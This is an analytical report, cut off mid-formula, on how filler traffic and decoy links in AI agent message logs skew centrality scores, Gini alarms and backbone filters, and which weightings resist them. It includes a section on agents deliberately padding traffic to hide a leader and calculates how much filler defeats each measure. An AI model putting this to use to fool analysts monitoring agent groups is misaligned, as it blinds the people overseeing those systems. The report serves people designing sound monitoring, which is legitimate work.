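# Padding traffic and decoy messages in AI agent communication graphs: effects on centrality measures and the weightings that resist them

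## How message logs become centrality scores

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to open files, run commands or send messages and checking the result before it continues. Developers increasingly run agents in groups that divide up a job and message one another as they work. The software that delivers the messages usually keeps a log. To study how a group organized itself and which agent led it, one can turn the log into a graph and score each agent by its position. These scores are called centrality measures. Sociologists developed most of them to study human groups, decades before language models existed.

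Padding traffic, or filler, consists of messages that agents send but the task doesn't require. These messages are logged with the rest, so they affect the centrality scores. Enough padding can make a group with a leader look like a group of equals, or put the wrong agent at the top of the ranking. The severity of the distortion depends on the centrality measure and on how the analyst weights each message.

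Prompts are a poor guide to which agents lead, so analysts have good reason to look for leaders in the message log. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, ran teams of coding agents in which one agent's prompt named it the coordinator, but no communication hub formed. An agent can also become central without being appointed. In one experiment in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), four identical agents could each read one message or give that right to another agent. In about a third of the records, one agent collected enough rights to read every fact, and accuracy rose by 18 percentage points over groups without transfers.

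### From a log to a graph

The log of Destefanis and Aste's 1,902 runs records the sender, recipient, size and time of each message, which is almost everything needed to build a communication graph. In this graph, every agent is a node, and a directed link from agent $i$ to agent $j$ represents the messages that $i$ sent to $j$. Each link has a numerical weight, $w_{ij}$, which is 0 where there is no link. *MOC* (2026), a paper on communication among language-model agents, defines such a graph and takes a link to mean that information flows from one agent to the other. However, a log shows only that a message was sent; the recipient may have ignored it or already known its contents.

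The analyst then has to decide what counts as a message, which is hardest for broadcasts. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s^3*, draw a link from the sender of a broadcast to every teammate. Destefanis and Aste leave broadcasts out when they map the lasting channels between pairs of agents. This choice matters a great deal in their sixteen-agent runs, which averaged 34.0 broadcasts and only 12.2 messages to a named teammate. Twelve of the twenty runs had no such named messages. Without the broadcasts, the average agent had 0.28 lasting partners out of a possible 15. Counting each broadcast as fifteen deliveries would add about 510 deliveries per run to the 12 named messages, and a single broadcast would link its sender to every teammate.

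Shared files raise the same problem, since an agent can write something once for the others to read. Destefanis and Aste make each file a node, with links for writing and reading. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep files out of the graph in *Silo-Bench*, a set of tasks in which each agent holds part of the data, and count a message whenever one agent reads a file that another wrote. Ignoring files altogether can badly understate how much a team communicates. When Destefanis and Aste required eight-agent teams to coordinate through files, direct messages fell from 134 to 26 per run on one version of the task.

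The agents that Jha and colleagues trained had to call a separate tool to open their mail, and they could leave it unopened. The researchers' graph has a link once a message arrives, whether or not the recipient opens it.

Which agents count as linked depends on how many messages a link requires. Destefanis and Aste had eight agents piece together a specification that no single agent held in full. When one message was enough for a link, nearly every agent was linked to the seven others, and a large part of the graph consisted of greetings. When a link required two messages, the average agent had outgoing links to about five others in one batch of runs and about three in another, though both batches used the same model and prompts.

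Link weights can be defined in even more ways. The simplest weight is a count of messages. A count of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, gives long messages more weight. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) assigns three numbers to each link: tokens, rounds of interaction and reasoning effort. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds 1 to a link each time an agent names another or nominates it to speak next.

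Finally, the graph depends on the period it covers, because agents behave differently at different times. In one batch of the specification runs, 90% of the pairs that ever exchanged a message had done so by about a fifth of the way from the first message to the last. In the other batch, the eight-agent teams took until about three fifths. A graph built only from early messages shows the agents' introductions, while merging the whole run mixes those introductions with the work. For longer-lived groups, *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) computes its scores separately for each week, which at least makes changes in structure visible.

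### Scores for single agents

Degree counts an agent's links. With $a_{ij}=1$ if there is a link from $i$ to $j$ and 0 otherwise,

$$k_i^{\text{out}}=\sum_j a_{ij},\qquad k_i^{\text{in}}=\sum_j a_{ji}.$$

In plain words, out-degree is how many agents $i$ writes to, and in-degree is how many write to it.

Strength adds up the weights instead:

$$s_i^{\text{out}}=\sum_j w_{ij},\qquad s_i^{\text{in}}=\sum_j w_{ji}.$$

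With message counts as weights, an agent's strength is the number of messages it sends or receives. Names for these measures vary across papers. Faulkner and colleagues use "degree centrality" for what this report calls in-strength. Degree usually means the number of distinct contacts, so one message and a thousand messages from the same colleague give the same degree but very different in-strengths.

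Betweenness measures how often an agent sits on the way between others. The sociologist Linton Freeman gave it a formal definition in 1977. It needs a length for each link, and the usual choice is $\ell_{ij}=1/w_{ij}$, so that heavy traffic makes for a short link. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its links. If $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ the number of those that pass through $v$, then in a group of $n$ agents

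$$B(v)=\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{s\neq v\neq t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}.$$

Betweenness is the share of shortest routes between other agents that run through $v$. The fraction in front divides by the number of ordered pairs of other agents to keep the score between 0 and 1; some papers leave this fraction out. An agent with high betweenness looks like a relay or a gatekeeper, though the log cannot show that anything travelled the whole route.

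PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, imagines a walker on the graph. With probability $d$, the damping factor, the walker follows one of the current agent's outgoing links, picking heavier links more often in proportion to their weight. Otherwise it jumps to an agent at random. The score of agent $v$ solves

$$P(v)=\frac{1-d}{n}+d\sum_u P(u)\,\frac{w_{uv}}{s_u^{\text{out}}},$$

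and it is the long-run share of the walker's visits that $v$ gets. (An agent that never sends anything gives the walker no link to follow, so standard software has it jump at random from there.) The usual damping factor is 0.85. An agent scores well if agents that score well themselves send it a large part of their mail. Sending a lot earns nothing directly. The formula also ignores how talkative a sender is overall, because it divides each weight by the sender's total.

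By 2026, researchers were applying these scores to language-model agents. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) computed degree, betweenness and PageRank for the agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Faulkner and colleagues used betweenness with inverse weights to check whether one type of leader controlled the flow of discussion, and found no significant concentration.

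### Scores for the whole group

A list of scores does not yet settle whether a group has a hierarchy. For that, analysts boil the list down to one number. The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income, is the most common. It adds up the gaps between the scores of every two agents and divides by $n$ times the total:

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|}{n\sum_i x_i}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all agents score the same. When one agent has everything it is $(n-1)/n$, so a group of ten can reach at most 0.9 and a group of four 0.75. A paper may report one minus the coefficient instead. Faulkner and colleagues print an equivalent formula, but the "Gini Index" of 0.97 for their most equal harvests must be one of these reversed values.

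The top share is cruder than the Gini coefficient but easier to read. It is the fraction of the total that belongs to the $k$ highest-scoring agents, often just the first. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) uses both measures. In one snapshot, the Gini coefficient was 0.582 for a quantity that taxes and refunds even out, and 0.745 for a raw count closer to the agents' activity. The top-ten share was 92–93% across the later snapshots. The baseline had only 22 seats, and the bootstrap interval around the 0.582, an estimate of its statistical uncertainty, ran from 0.41 to 0.72, so a difference of a few hundredths means little.

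Freeman's degree centralization looks at the links alone. Ignore their direction, let $k_i$ be the number of agents with which $i$ has a link, and let $k^*$ be the largest of these numbers. Then

$$C=\frac{\sum_i (k^*-k_i)}{(n-1)(n-2)}.$$

Degree centralization is 1 for a star, in which one agent is linked to each of the others and there are no other links, and 0 for a complete graph, in which every agent is linked to every other. Jha and colleagues use a directed version, with in-degrees in the numerator and $(n-1)^2$ in the denominator. That version reaches 1 only if one agent receives messages from all the others and no other agent receives any, so the score falls when the hub replies.

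Such numbers can be signs of hierarchy because in a hierarchy a few agents give out the work and collect the results, so messages, links and routes concentrate on them. Some tasks call for that structure. For the simplest tasks in their set, such as finding the largest of many numbers, Liu and colleagues consider the best arrangement to be a star or a tree, with one agent gathering everybody's partial results.

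The reverse inference, from unequal message counts to a leader, is less reliable. Jha and colleagues gave each of four agents a private number and asked the team for the full sorted list. When all four shared one reward, each learned to broadcast its number once, the Gini coefficient of messages sent fell from 0.30 to 0.04, and the success rate in training rose from 3% to 93%. The low coefficient reflected a real lack of hierarchy in those teams. When each agent instead earned a reward for its own answer, the coefficient rose to 0.45, but success stayed under 10%. The most active agent was mostly writing to the two least active ones, which sent nothing in 39% and 85% of teams. The inequality came from these silent agents, so it would be a stretch to call the busiest agent a leader.

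### A ten-agent example

A small made-up group can show what filler does to each score. A coordinator sends 10 messages to each of nine workers, and each worker sends 10 back. The workers do not write to each other. The log therefore holds 180 messages, 90 of them from the coordinator. Edge weights are message counts.

| Score | Coordinator | Each worker |
|---|---|---|
| Out-degree and in-degree | 9 | 1 |
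| Messages sent (out-strength) | 90 | 10 |
| Share of all messages sent | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| Betweenness | 1 | 0 |
| PageRank, damping factor 0.85 | 0.468 | 0.059 |

The betweenness scores reflect the coordinator's place on every shortest path between workers, since a message from one worker to another could only travel through it. Every worker also sends all its messages to the coordinator, so the coordinator's PageRank, $P$, is 85% of the workers' combined PageRank plus a tenth of the random jumps. This gives $P=0.015+0.85\,(1-P)$, so $P=0.865/1.85\approx 0.468$. The score stays below one half because a random walker that reaches the coordinator nearly always leaves at the next step.

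Degree centralization is 1, as expected for a star (Jha and colleagues' directed version gives 72/81, or 0.89). The top share of messages sent is 0.5, five times an even split. Only the nine coordinator-worker pairs differ in messages sent, each by 80, so the Gini coefficient of messages sent is $(9\cdot 80)/(10\cdot 180)=0.40$.

That last number looks low for a group with such a clear leader because the workers reply. In a star where every message gets an answer, the workers together send half of all messages, and the Gini coefficient is $\tfrac12-\tfrac1n$, which stays below one half however large the group is. For four agents it is 0.25, which is less than the 0.30 that Jha and colleagues measured in untrained teams with no particular leader. So a Gini coefficient of messages means little without some idea of what the group would look like with a leader and without one. The coefficient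 also depends on which scores go into the formula. The same ten agents give 0.37 for PageRank and 0.90 for betweenness.

The choice of weight can change the scores even more. Suppose the coordinator's instructions run to 20 tokens each and the workers' reports to 200. The coordinator now sends 1,800 of 19,800 tokens, a share of 0.09, and the Gini coefficient of tokens sent drops to about 0.01. By that measure the group is flat, even though no agent has sent any filler. Betweenness and PageRank do not change, because the coordinator is still the only route between workers and every agent still splits its outgoing traffic in the same proportions.

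### Filler and where it comes from

Uniform chatter is filler that agents send equally between all pairs of agents. A decoy link joins two agents that have no working relation and exists only because of filler. Uniform chatter can create decoy links. In the ten-agent example, it adds messages to the 18 real links and creates 72 decoy links, one in each direction between every two workers.

Filler can come from wasteful habit, spam or deliberate disguise. Out of habit, agents greet one another, confirm receipt and repeat themselves, with nobody intending any effect on the graph. In Jha and colleagues' number task, one broadcast per agent is enough, yet over the second half of training 26% of the teams with a shared reward still had agents that did nothing but broadcast, at least one of them more than once. The researchers had anticipated the problem, since their prompt includes an instruction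 not to repeat statements just to stay active. Spammers want recipients to react, for example by giving them attention, votes or money, and any damage to an analyst's graph is a side effect. In deliberate disguise, an agent or whoever runs it sends filler so that a reader of the log will misjudge who leads.

An analyst cannot tell from centrality scores whether padding comes from habit, spam or an attempt to hide a leader, because logs with the same weights give the same scores. Any of the three can make a group look less centralized or make the wrong agent look like the leader. If each of the ten agents sends every other agent a single greeting, the graph becomes complete and degree centralization falls from 1 to 0. If a worker posts a few hundred status updates, it will outrank the coordinator on messages sent. The cause still matters when the analyst picks a remedy. Habit and spam don't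 change in response to the analyst's choice of measure, so a measure that works against them now will probably keep working. But someone who is hiding a leader can find out which measure is in use and design the padding to distort it.

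## Message counts under even and uneven filler

Suppose every agent sends the same number of filler messages, $t$, on top of its real ones. Agent $i$'s count of messages sent then rises from $x_i$ to $x_i+t$. The gap between any two agents stays the same, because $t$ cancels, and so does the ranking. Only the total changes, from $S$ real messages to $S+T$, where $T=nt$ is all the filler together. The Gini coefficient divides the gaps by that total:

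$$G'=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|}{n(S+T)}=G\cdot\frac{S}{S+T}.$$

If half of the log is filler spread evenly across the agents, the Gini coefficient of message counts is half of what it was without the filler. Vila, Saulo and Quintino (2026), in *Unifying the Hoover and Gini indices*, give the same rule for incomes: adding an amount $c$ to everyone's income multiplies the coefficient by $\mu/(\mu+c)$, where $\mu$ is the mean income before the addition. An equal payment to everyone does make people more equal, but filler doesn't give the workers any more say in the group.

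In the ten-agent example, uniform chatter means that each agent sends $c$ messages to each of the other nine. This covers all 90 ordered pairs and adds $9c$ to each agent's count.

| Filler per ordered pair | Messages in the log | Coordinator's share | Gini coefficient | Coordinator's lead over each worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 80 |
| 1 | 270 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 80 |
| 2 | 360 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 80 |
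| 10 | 1,080 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 80 |
| 100 | 9,180 | 0.108 | 0.008 | 80 |

With 10 filler messages per pair, the coordinator sends 180 messages and each worker sends 100. The message counts are nearly equal as measured by the Gini coefficient, but the coordinator still ranks first.

### Alarms fail before rankings do

An analyst who monitors many groups may ignore the rankings and set an alarm for any group whose Gini coefficient exceeds a fixed value $g$. Evenly spread filler prevents the alarm once $T$ reaches $S(G/g-1)$. For the ten-agent group and an alarm at 0.3, that is 60 messages, less than one per pair. However, perfectly even filler never moves the coordinator out of first place, and a little randomness doesn't change this. If the filler on each pair varies by chance around 10, the difference between two agents' totals fluctuates by about 13 messages, far less than the coordinator's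 lead of 80.

*Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* compares its coefficients with a fixed reference of 0.7, just below the raw count's coefficient of 0.745. If every agent had added the same amount of filler, raising the total count by 6.5%, the coefficient would have fallen below 0.7. The paper wisely treats the comparison as descriptive, since the uncertainty range around 0.745 is 0.57 to 0.84 even without filler.

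Group size makes a fixed threshold even harder to choose. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) measured how unevenly groups of language-model agents share their reasoning effort and found a Gini coefficient of 0.20 for 8 agents and 0.39 for 512. Padding spread evenly across the agents and equal to 95% of the real effort would make the group of 512 look as equal as the group of 8. Between repeated runs with different random seeds, the coefficient varied by about 0.018 around a mean of 0.37. Even padding of just 5% would lower the coefficient by about the same amount, so an analyst could easily mistake the effect of a little filler for random variation.

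The share of centrality held by the top nodes has the same weakness. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of activity on the agent platform Moltbook, measures concentration as the share of total centrality held by the top 1% of nodes. For a score like strength, filler spread evenly across nodes pulls that share towards 1%.

Plain degree fails with much less filler than strength does, since a single greeting from every agent to every other gives them all the same degree as the coordinator. This can be fixed by counting a link only if it carries at least some minimum number of messages. If every pair carries $c$ filler messages, real links in the example carry $c+10$ and decoy links $c$, so any minimum from $c+1$ to $c+10$ restores the star, but the analyst has to know roughly what $c$ is to choose one. A minimum of two messages, as in Destefanis and Aste's stricter graphs, removes only links that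 carry a single message.

### When some agents send more filler than others

Uneven filler can change the ranking. If agents $i$ and $j$ send $f_i$ and $f_j$ filler messages, $j$ overtakes $i$ once $f_j-f_i$ exceeds $x_i-x_j$. In the ten-agent example, one worker needs 81 filler messages to outrank the coordinator. This raises the Gini coefficient from 0.40 to 0.49, which would trigger an alarm, but an analyst who investigated would find the worker wrongly ranked first.

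The effect on inequality depends on who sends the filler. If every agent pads in proportion to its real traffic, each agent's share of messages and the Gini coefficient stay the same. Inequality rises if the busiest agents pad most, and falls faster than the dilution formula predicts if the quiet agents do. Splitting one actor's total over several fake accounts can also raise or lower the coefficient, as Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) show in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*.

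Moltbook's first days are an example of uneven filler. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, collected 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from 6,159 active agents. The Gini coefficient of activity was 0.839, and 34.1% of the messages were exact duplicates, including 2,050 copies of a cryptocurrency advertisement. If every agent had sent the same number of duplicates, the dilution formula would give a real coefficient of $0.839/0.659\approx1.27$, but a Gini coefficient can't exceed 1. The same limit means that evenly spread filler can make up at most $1-G'$ of any log, which is 16.1% here. Some accounts must therefore have sent far more duplicates than others. Whether removing the duplicates would raise or lower the coefficient depends on whether those accounts were otherwise busy or quiet.

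Filler can also be even across senders but uneven across recipients. If each of the ten agents sends nine filler messages, and all but worker A send theirs to A, the ranking by messages sent doesn't change, as the formula implies. But A now receives at least 91 messages, 10 real and 81 filler. If A sends its own nine to another worker, the coordinator still receives 90, and A ranks first on in-strength. Uniform chatter avoids this because it adds the same amount to every agent's sent and received totals.

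### The symmetric case

The most damaging filler comes from the agents that have little real traffic. If every worker sends 10 filler messages to each of the other eight workers and the coordinator sends none, the filler adds 720 messages, four times the real traffic. Each worker then sends 90 messages in total, as many as the coordinator, and each of the 90 ordered pairs of agents carries 10.

In this log, no score that depends only on message volumes can single out the coordinator, and this includes strength, betweenness and PageRank. If the volumes are written as a table with a row for each sender and a column for each recipient, every entry off the diagonal is 10. Swapping the names of the coordinator and any worker leaves the table unchanged, so the two agents must have the same score.

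This assumes that the score ignores node names, as standard measures do. *Centrality Measures in Networks* (2016) builds this into its definition of a symmetric statistic. *Structural Properties of DomiRank Centrality* (2026) says that a sound measure must give interchangeable nodes equal scores, an idea it traces to work by Sabidussi in 1966. *Fixed-Point Centrality for Networks* (2022) proves that, for a broad family of scores, all nodes score the same if relabelling can put any node in the place of any other without altering the graph.

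That paper adds that the property may not hold for graph neural networks, machine-learning models that take a graph as input. Such a model might well give one of the ten agents a higher score, but its choice would still be a guess, because ten different groups, each with a different agent as coordinator, could have produced the same table. If all ten are equally likely, any method that uses only the table will name the right coordinator one time in ten on average.

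The central limit of volume measures is that they contain no information about who leads once filler has made the volumes equal. This applies separately to each kind of volume the analyst can measure. If filler messages are much longer or shorter than real ones, message counts can be equal while token counts differ, and the token graph may still reveal the coordinator.

Near-equality also matters, because the scores change gradually around the point where they are equal. If the workers exchange 9 messages per pair instead of the 10 that produce equality, each sends 82 and the coordinator ranks first with 90. At 11 per pair, each worker sends 98 and the coordinator ranks last. In a real log, where the amounts vary by chance, the ranking near equality is mostly noise.

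### Subtracting a common baseline

Short of that limit, real links are still heavier than decoy links, so an analyst can try to recover them. The simplest method is to subtract the same number $c$ from every link weight. If every pair gets the same amount of filler, setting $c$ to that amount restores the original graph and all its scores exactly. With 10 filler messages per pair in the ten-agent example, the weights of the 18 real links drop from 20 to 10, and those of the 72 decoy links drop from 10 to 0.

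The analyst usually has to estimate $c$ from the log. The weight of the lightest link equals $c$ if the filler is constant and at least one pair has no real traffic. The median weight is less sensitive to a stray value, but it is accurate only if more than half of the pairs carry nothing but filler, as 72 of 90 do in the example. The median would fail badly in *HBEE* (2026), which simulates an organization of language-model agents, with software that routes messages through fixed channels. The routing left 55.6% of the pairs at the same ceiling of 3,960 message exposures, so the median equals the maximum, and subtracting it would leave no pair with a positive weight.

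When filler is random, with messages arriving independently at an average of $c$ per pair, the count on a pair typically differs from $c$ by about $\sqrt{c}$. If $c=10$, subtracting 10 from every count and setting negative results to zero still leaves about 30 of the 72 decoy links, because their counts happened to be above average. Together they carry about 90 false messages, half as many as the real ones. For strength, this error can be reduced by keeping the negative values when adding up. The errors then largely cancel, and an agent's total is off by only about 9 messages. This doesn't work for degree and betweenness, since a link has to be either in the graph or out of it.

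Keeping only links that recur doesn't help much either. *Network structure from rich but noisy data* (2017) inferred a social network from repeated measurements. In that network, an observed link had a 23% chance of being false, but two or more observations of the same link raised the probability that it was real above 90%. Filtering by recurrence works when errors seldom affect the same pair twice, but it would keep links between agents that merely greet each other every morning.

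### The disparity filter

A more careful approach is to compare each link's weight with a null model, which describes the weights expected by chance, and keep only the links that are surprisingly heavy. Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009) proposed one such method, the disparity filter, in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*. *Theory-Driven Network Backbones for Bipartite Projections* (2026) still lists it among the most used methods of this kind. The filter scores each link by its share of an agent's traffic, so a quiet agent's main contact can count as much as a busy agent's.

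Let an agent have $k$ links, and let one of them carry a share $p$ of the agent's total. The null model splits the total at random: picture a stick of length 1, cut at $k-1$ random places into $k$ pieces. The probability that a given piece is at least $p$ long is the link's p-value,

$$1-(k-1)\int_0^{p}(1-x)^{k-2}\,dx=(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

A small p-value means a random split would rarely give the link so much traffic. In a directed graph, the filter applies this test to the sender's outgoing traffic and, separately, to the recipient's incoming traffic. It keeps the link if either p-value is below the chosen level, often 5%. On a network of US airports with passenger numbers as weights, the filter at the 5% level kept 17% of the links, which carried 83% of the passengers.

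Now apply the filter to the ten-agent example with $c$ filler messages on every ordered pair. Every agent has nine outgoing links. A worker sends $10+c$ of its $10+9c$ messages to the coordinator, so the p-value of that link at the worker's end is

$$\left(1-\frac{10+c}{10+9c}\right)^{8}.$$

With 3 filler messages per pair, the worker sends 13 of its 37 messages to the coordinator, and the p-value is 0.031. With 4, it sends 14 of 46, and the p-value is 0.055. Links to the coordinator therefore survive at the 5% level with 3 filler messages per pair but not with 4. The same is true of links from the coordinator, because a worker's incoming traffic has the same proportions. No link passes the test at the coordinator's end, because the coordinator's traffic splits evenly over nine links, giving each a share of 1/9 and a p-value of 0.39.

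The filter also fails when there is no filler. In the unpadded star, a worker has only one link in each direction, and Serrano and colleagues test such a link only from the other end, which here is the hub. The p-value there is 0.39, so the filter deletes the whole graph. It finds the star with 1, 2 or 3 filler messages per pair, but returns nothing with 0 or with 4 or more.

A longer log doesn't help, because the formula uses only shares. In this example, the filter fails once filler per pair reaches about 38% of the real traffic on a link. With 100 real messages per link instead of 10, that is about 38 filler messages per pair. Serrano and colleagues accept the criticism that their filter works only where weights vary a great deal, and uniform filler removes that variation.

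### Tests that use the counts

One message out of three and 100 out of 300 are the same share, but the second is much stronger evidence. Count-based tests account for this. In *From Relational Data to Graphs*, Casiraghi, Nanumyan and colleagues (2017) treat messages as random draws from an urn and keep a link if its count is higher than the draws would plausibly give. They tested this on records of 721,889 close encounters between students and staff at MIT. Only 626 of 2,952 links were significant at the 1% level, but these held 85.5% of the encounters. A standard community-detection algorithm found three groups in the raw graph and six in the filtered one, and the six matched the known classes and laboratories better.

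The simplest version of their null model spreads all messages evenly over all pairs. Against this baseline, random filler with a mean of $c$ hides a real excess only when its typical fluctuation, about $\sqrt{c}$, is comparable to that excess. For an excess of 10 messages, the two are equal at $c=100$. A test at the 5% level demands a clearer margin and so loses the link sooner. The baseline is also slightly too high, because the real messages count towards the average: it comes to $c+2$ in the ten-agent example, which leaves a measured excess of 8. The count test still tolerates much more filler than the disparity filter:

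| Filler per ordered pair | Disparity filter, p-value of a real link | Count test with an even baseline, p-value of a real link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 18 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

These values are for links with exactly the average amount of filler. If the filler is random with a mean of 10, about 12 of the 18 real links pass the count test, and on average fewer than one of the 72 decoy links does. The coordinator is plainly visible in the links that pass. A longer log also helps, because with ten times the data and the same mix, the excess grows tenfold and the fluctuation only about threefold.

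The choice of null model matters as much as the use of counts. The noise-corrected backbone, which Coscia and Neffke (2017) introduced in *Network Backboning with Noisy Data*, is also a count-based test, but its baseline depends on both agents. The expected number of messages from $i$ to $j$ is

$$\frac{s_i^{\text{out}}\,s_j^{\text{in}}}{\sum_k s_k^{\text{out}}},$$

so two busy agents need a lot of traffic between them before their link looks surprising. In tests on artificial networks with 200 nodes, this method recovered the true links better than the disparity filter once the noise was substantial, though the researchers told every adjustable method how many links to return, which an analyst wouldn't know.

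That baseline is poorly suited to finding a leader because it treats the coordinator's high total as given, and that total is most of what makes the coordinator stand out. Without filler, the expected count on a link from the coordinator to a worker is already $90\cdot10/180=5$, so the excess is 5 messages rather than 10. With 10 filler messages per pair, the expected count is 16.7 against an observed 20, so the excess shrinks to 3.3, less than the typical fluctuation of about 4. If the p-value is computed directly from the binomial distribution, an option in Coscia and Neffke's software, it rises from about 0.03 without filler to about 0.09 with one filler message per pair. The coordinator's links therefore lose significance at even lower filler levels under this test than under the disparity filter.

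Coscia and Neffke intended hub links to count as unremarkable. In their toy example, the backbone drops a hub's links to its neighbours and keeps a weaker link between two of those neighbours. Their baseline also helps when some agents send more filler than others. If one worker sends 30 filler messages to everybody while the others send 10, an even baseline would flag all of that worker's links, whereas a baseline that includes its total would mostly discount them. But message totals can't show whether an agent is busy because it leads or because it sends filler, so the analyst has to assume one or the other when choosing the baseline.

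All of these tests need a significance level, and the number of surviving links depends on it. *Fast nonparametric inference of network backbones for weighted graph sparsification* (Kirkley, 2024) avoids that choice by picking the set of links that gives the shortest description of all the weights. In its simulations, the method recovered the real links almost perfectly when links were plentiful and decoys were about a thousandth as heavy as real links, but recovery vanished when the two had the same average weight. On the ten-agent example, the paper's global criterion recovers the star with one filler message per pair and returns an empty graph with ten. It needs a larger contrast between real and decoy links than the even-baseline test does because, under its model, weights vary widely even within each group of links.

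### Why every repair fails in the symmetric case

When all 90 pairs carry 10 messages, subtracting the lightest or the median weight leaves zero everywhere. Under the disparity filter, every link has a share of 1/9 at both ends and a p-value of 0.39. An even baseline gives an expected count of 10, equal to the observed count. The noise-corrected baseline is $90\cdot90/900=9$ for every link, including the coordinator's. Changing the significance level doesn't help, because any level keeps all the links or none. Kirkley's method can return an empty backbone when weights are sufficiently alike.

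As with the scores, a repair that starts from the table of volumes has the same input whichever agent leads, so it cannot distinguish the coordinator's links from the workers'. Subtracting the 720 messages between workers would restore the star exactly, but to know that those messages were filler, the analyst would have to look at their content, their timing, or what the recipients did next.

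## Betweenness when decoy links open direct paths

An agent's betweenness depends on other agents lacking direct links to one another. White and Borgatti (1994) recount in *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs* Freeman's proof that the centre of a star, whose outer points have no links with one another, has the highest possible score. The coordinator in the ten-agent example is the centre of such a star until decoy links give pairs of workers a path around it.

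### Without weights

Suppose that a single message creates a link and that all links have the same length. If two workers send each other one greeting, the shortest paths between them no longer pass through the coordinator. The nine workers form 36 pairs, so 72 greetings make the graph complete. Every shortest path is then a direct link, and all ten agents have a betweenness of 0.

Most of the damage comes earlier, because a decoy link also creates alternative routes between other agents. If worker A exchanges greetings with the other eight workers, only eight pairs gain a direct path. But the remaining 28 pairs can now reach each other through A as easily as through the coordinator, so A and the coordinator each have a betweenness of 0.39. The same 16 greetings leave the coordinator's degree at 9 and lower its unweighted PageRank from 0.47 to 0.25, so betweenness is the most fragile of the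 three measures.

Random decoys do less harm. If they linked nine pairs of workers, a quarter of all worker pairs, the coordinator would have a betweenness of about 0.6. In graphs without such a dominant hub, betweenness levels out sooner as links are added. *The Robustness of Structural Features in Species Interaction Networks* (2025) added missing links to ecological networks and found that the variance of both betweenness and PageRank was consistently low once a quarter of the possible missing links were in place.

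### What weights buy

With the usual length of $1/w$, a path through the coordinator on two links of weight $w$ has length $2/w$, and a direct decoy link of weight $f$ has length $1/f$. The coordinator's path is shorter as long as

$$f<\frac{w}{2}.$$

In the example $w=10$, so every shortest path between workers runs through the coordinator as long as each pair of workers exchanges at most 4 messages each way. At 5 messages, the direct route ties with the route through the coordinator, and the coordinator's betweenness is 0.5. At 6, its betweenness is 0, although it still sends 90 messages and each worker sends only 58.

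Uniform chatter also pads the coordinator's own links, which helps it keep its betweenness. With $c$ filler messages on every ordered pair, the condition becomes $c<(10+c)/2$, or $c<10$. The coordinator's betweenness is 1 at 9 filler messages per pair, 0.5 at 10 and 0 at 11, even though message counts still rank it first. Filtering out decoy links before computing paths delays the collapse, provided the filter can still recognize them.

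The collapse is sudden because betweenness counts only the shortest route between each pair, so a route that is even 1% longer adds nothing. As filler grows, the coordinator's advantage shrinks steadily, but its score stays the same until the direct route becomes the shorter one. In the example all 36 pairs have the same weights, so they all switch at once. If the amount of filler varies randomly from pair to pair, they switch at different times, and the coordinator's betweenness is roughly 0.85, 0.5 and 0.25 for averages of 5, 10 and 15 filler messages per pair.

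### Stability and continuity

Segarra and Ribeiro (2014), in *Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs*, made this weakness precise. They compare two graphs, $G$ and $H$, that have the same links but different weights, and define the distance $d(G,H)$ as the sum of the differences in weight over all links. A score $C$ is stable if, for every node $v$,

$$|C_G(v)-C_H(v)|\le K_G\,d(G,H),$$

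where the constant $K_G$ may depend on $G$ but not on $H$. In other words, a small change in the weights can cause only a proportionately small change in the score. Continuity is a weaker requirement: the change in the score must shrink to nothing as the change in the weights does.

Strength is stable with a constant of 1, since an agent's total can't change by more than the combined change in all the weights. Closeness, which is based on an agent's total distance to the others, is stable too. So is eigenvector centrality, a relative of PageRank in which an agent's score depends on the scores of its contacts. Betweenness is neither stable nor continuous. In Segarra and Ribeiro's counterexample, two relays provide equally long routes between two groups of three nodes. Each relay gets half the credit for 18 ordered pairs, an unnormalized score of 9. If one relay's route becomes longer by any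 amount, its score drops to 0.

Their alternative removes a node and adds up how much longer the shortest paths between the others become:

$$S(v)=\sum_{s\neq v\neq t}\bigl[\ell_{-v}(s,t)-\ell(s,t)\bigr].$$

Here $\ell(s,t)$ is the length of the shortest path from $s$ to $t$, and $\ell_{-v}(s,t)$ is the length of the shortest path between them after $v$ is removed. A relay scores close to zero if it has a nearly equal substitute and high if removing it would force a long detour, whereas ordinary betweenness can give both kinds of relay the same score.

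Segarra and Ribeiro tested the measures on random networks by changing every weight by up to 1%. In networks of 100 nodes, the largest shift in the betweenness ranking averaged 5.9 places, against 2.7 for the stable version of betweenness and 1.8 for strength. The top five nodes by betweenness kept their places in about 60% of networks, compared with 75% to 95% for the other measures. The stable version seems to measure much the same thing as the original, because their rankings differed by an average of 4.2 places per node, the smallest difference between any two measures compared.

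These results concern small random errors in the weights of existing links, which is a milder problem than filler. A new decoy link lies outside the theory altogether, since its length goes from infinite to finite. In the ten-agent example without filler, the coordinator's stable score is infinite, because its removal leaves the workers with no route to each other. One filler message per ordered pair brings the score down to 58.9. With $c$ messages it is

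$$72\left(\frac1c-\frac{2}{10+c}\right)$$

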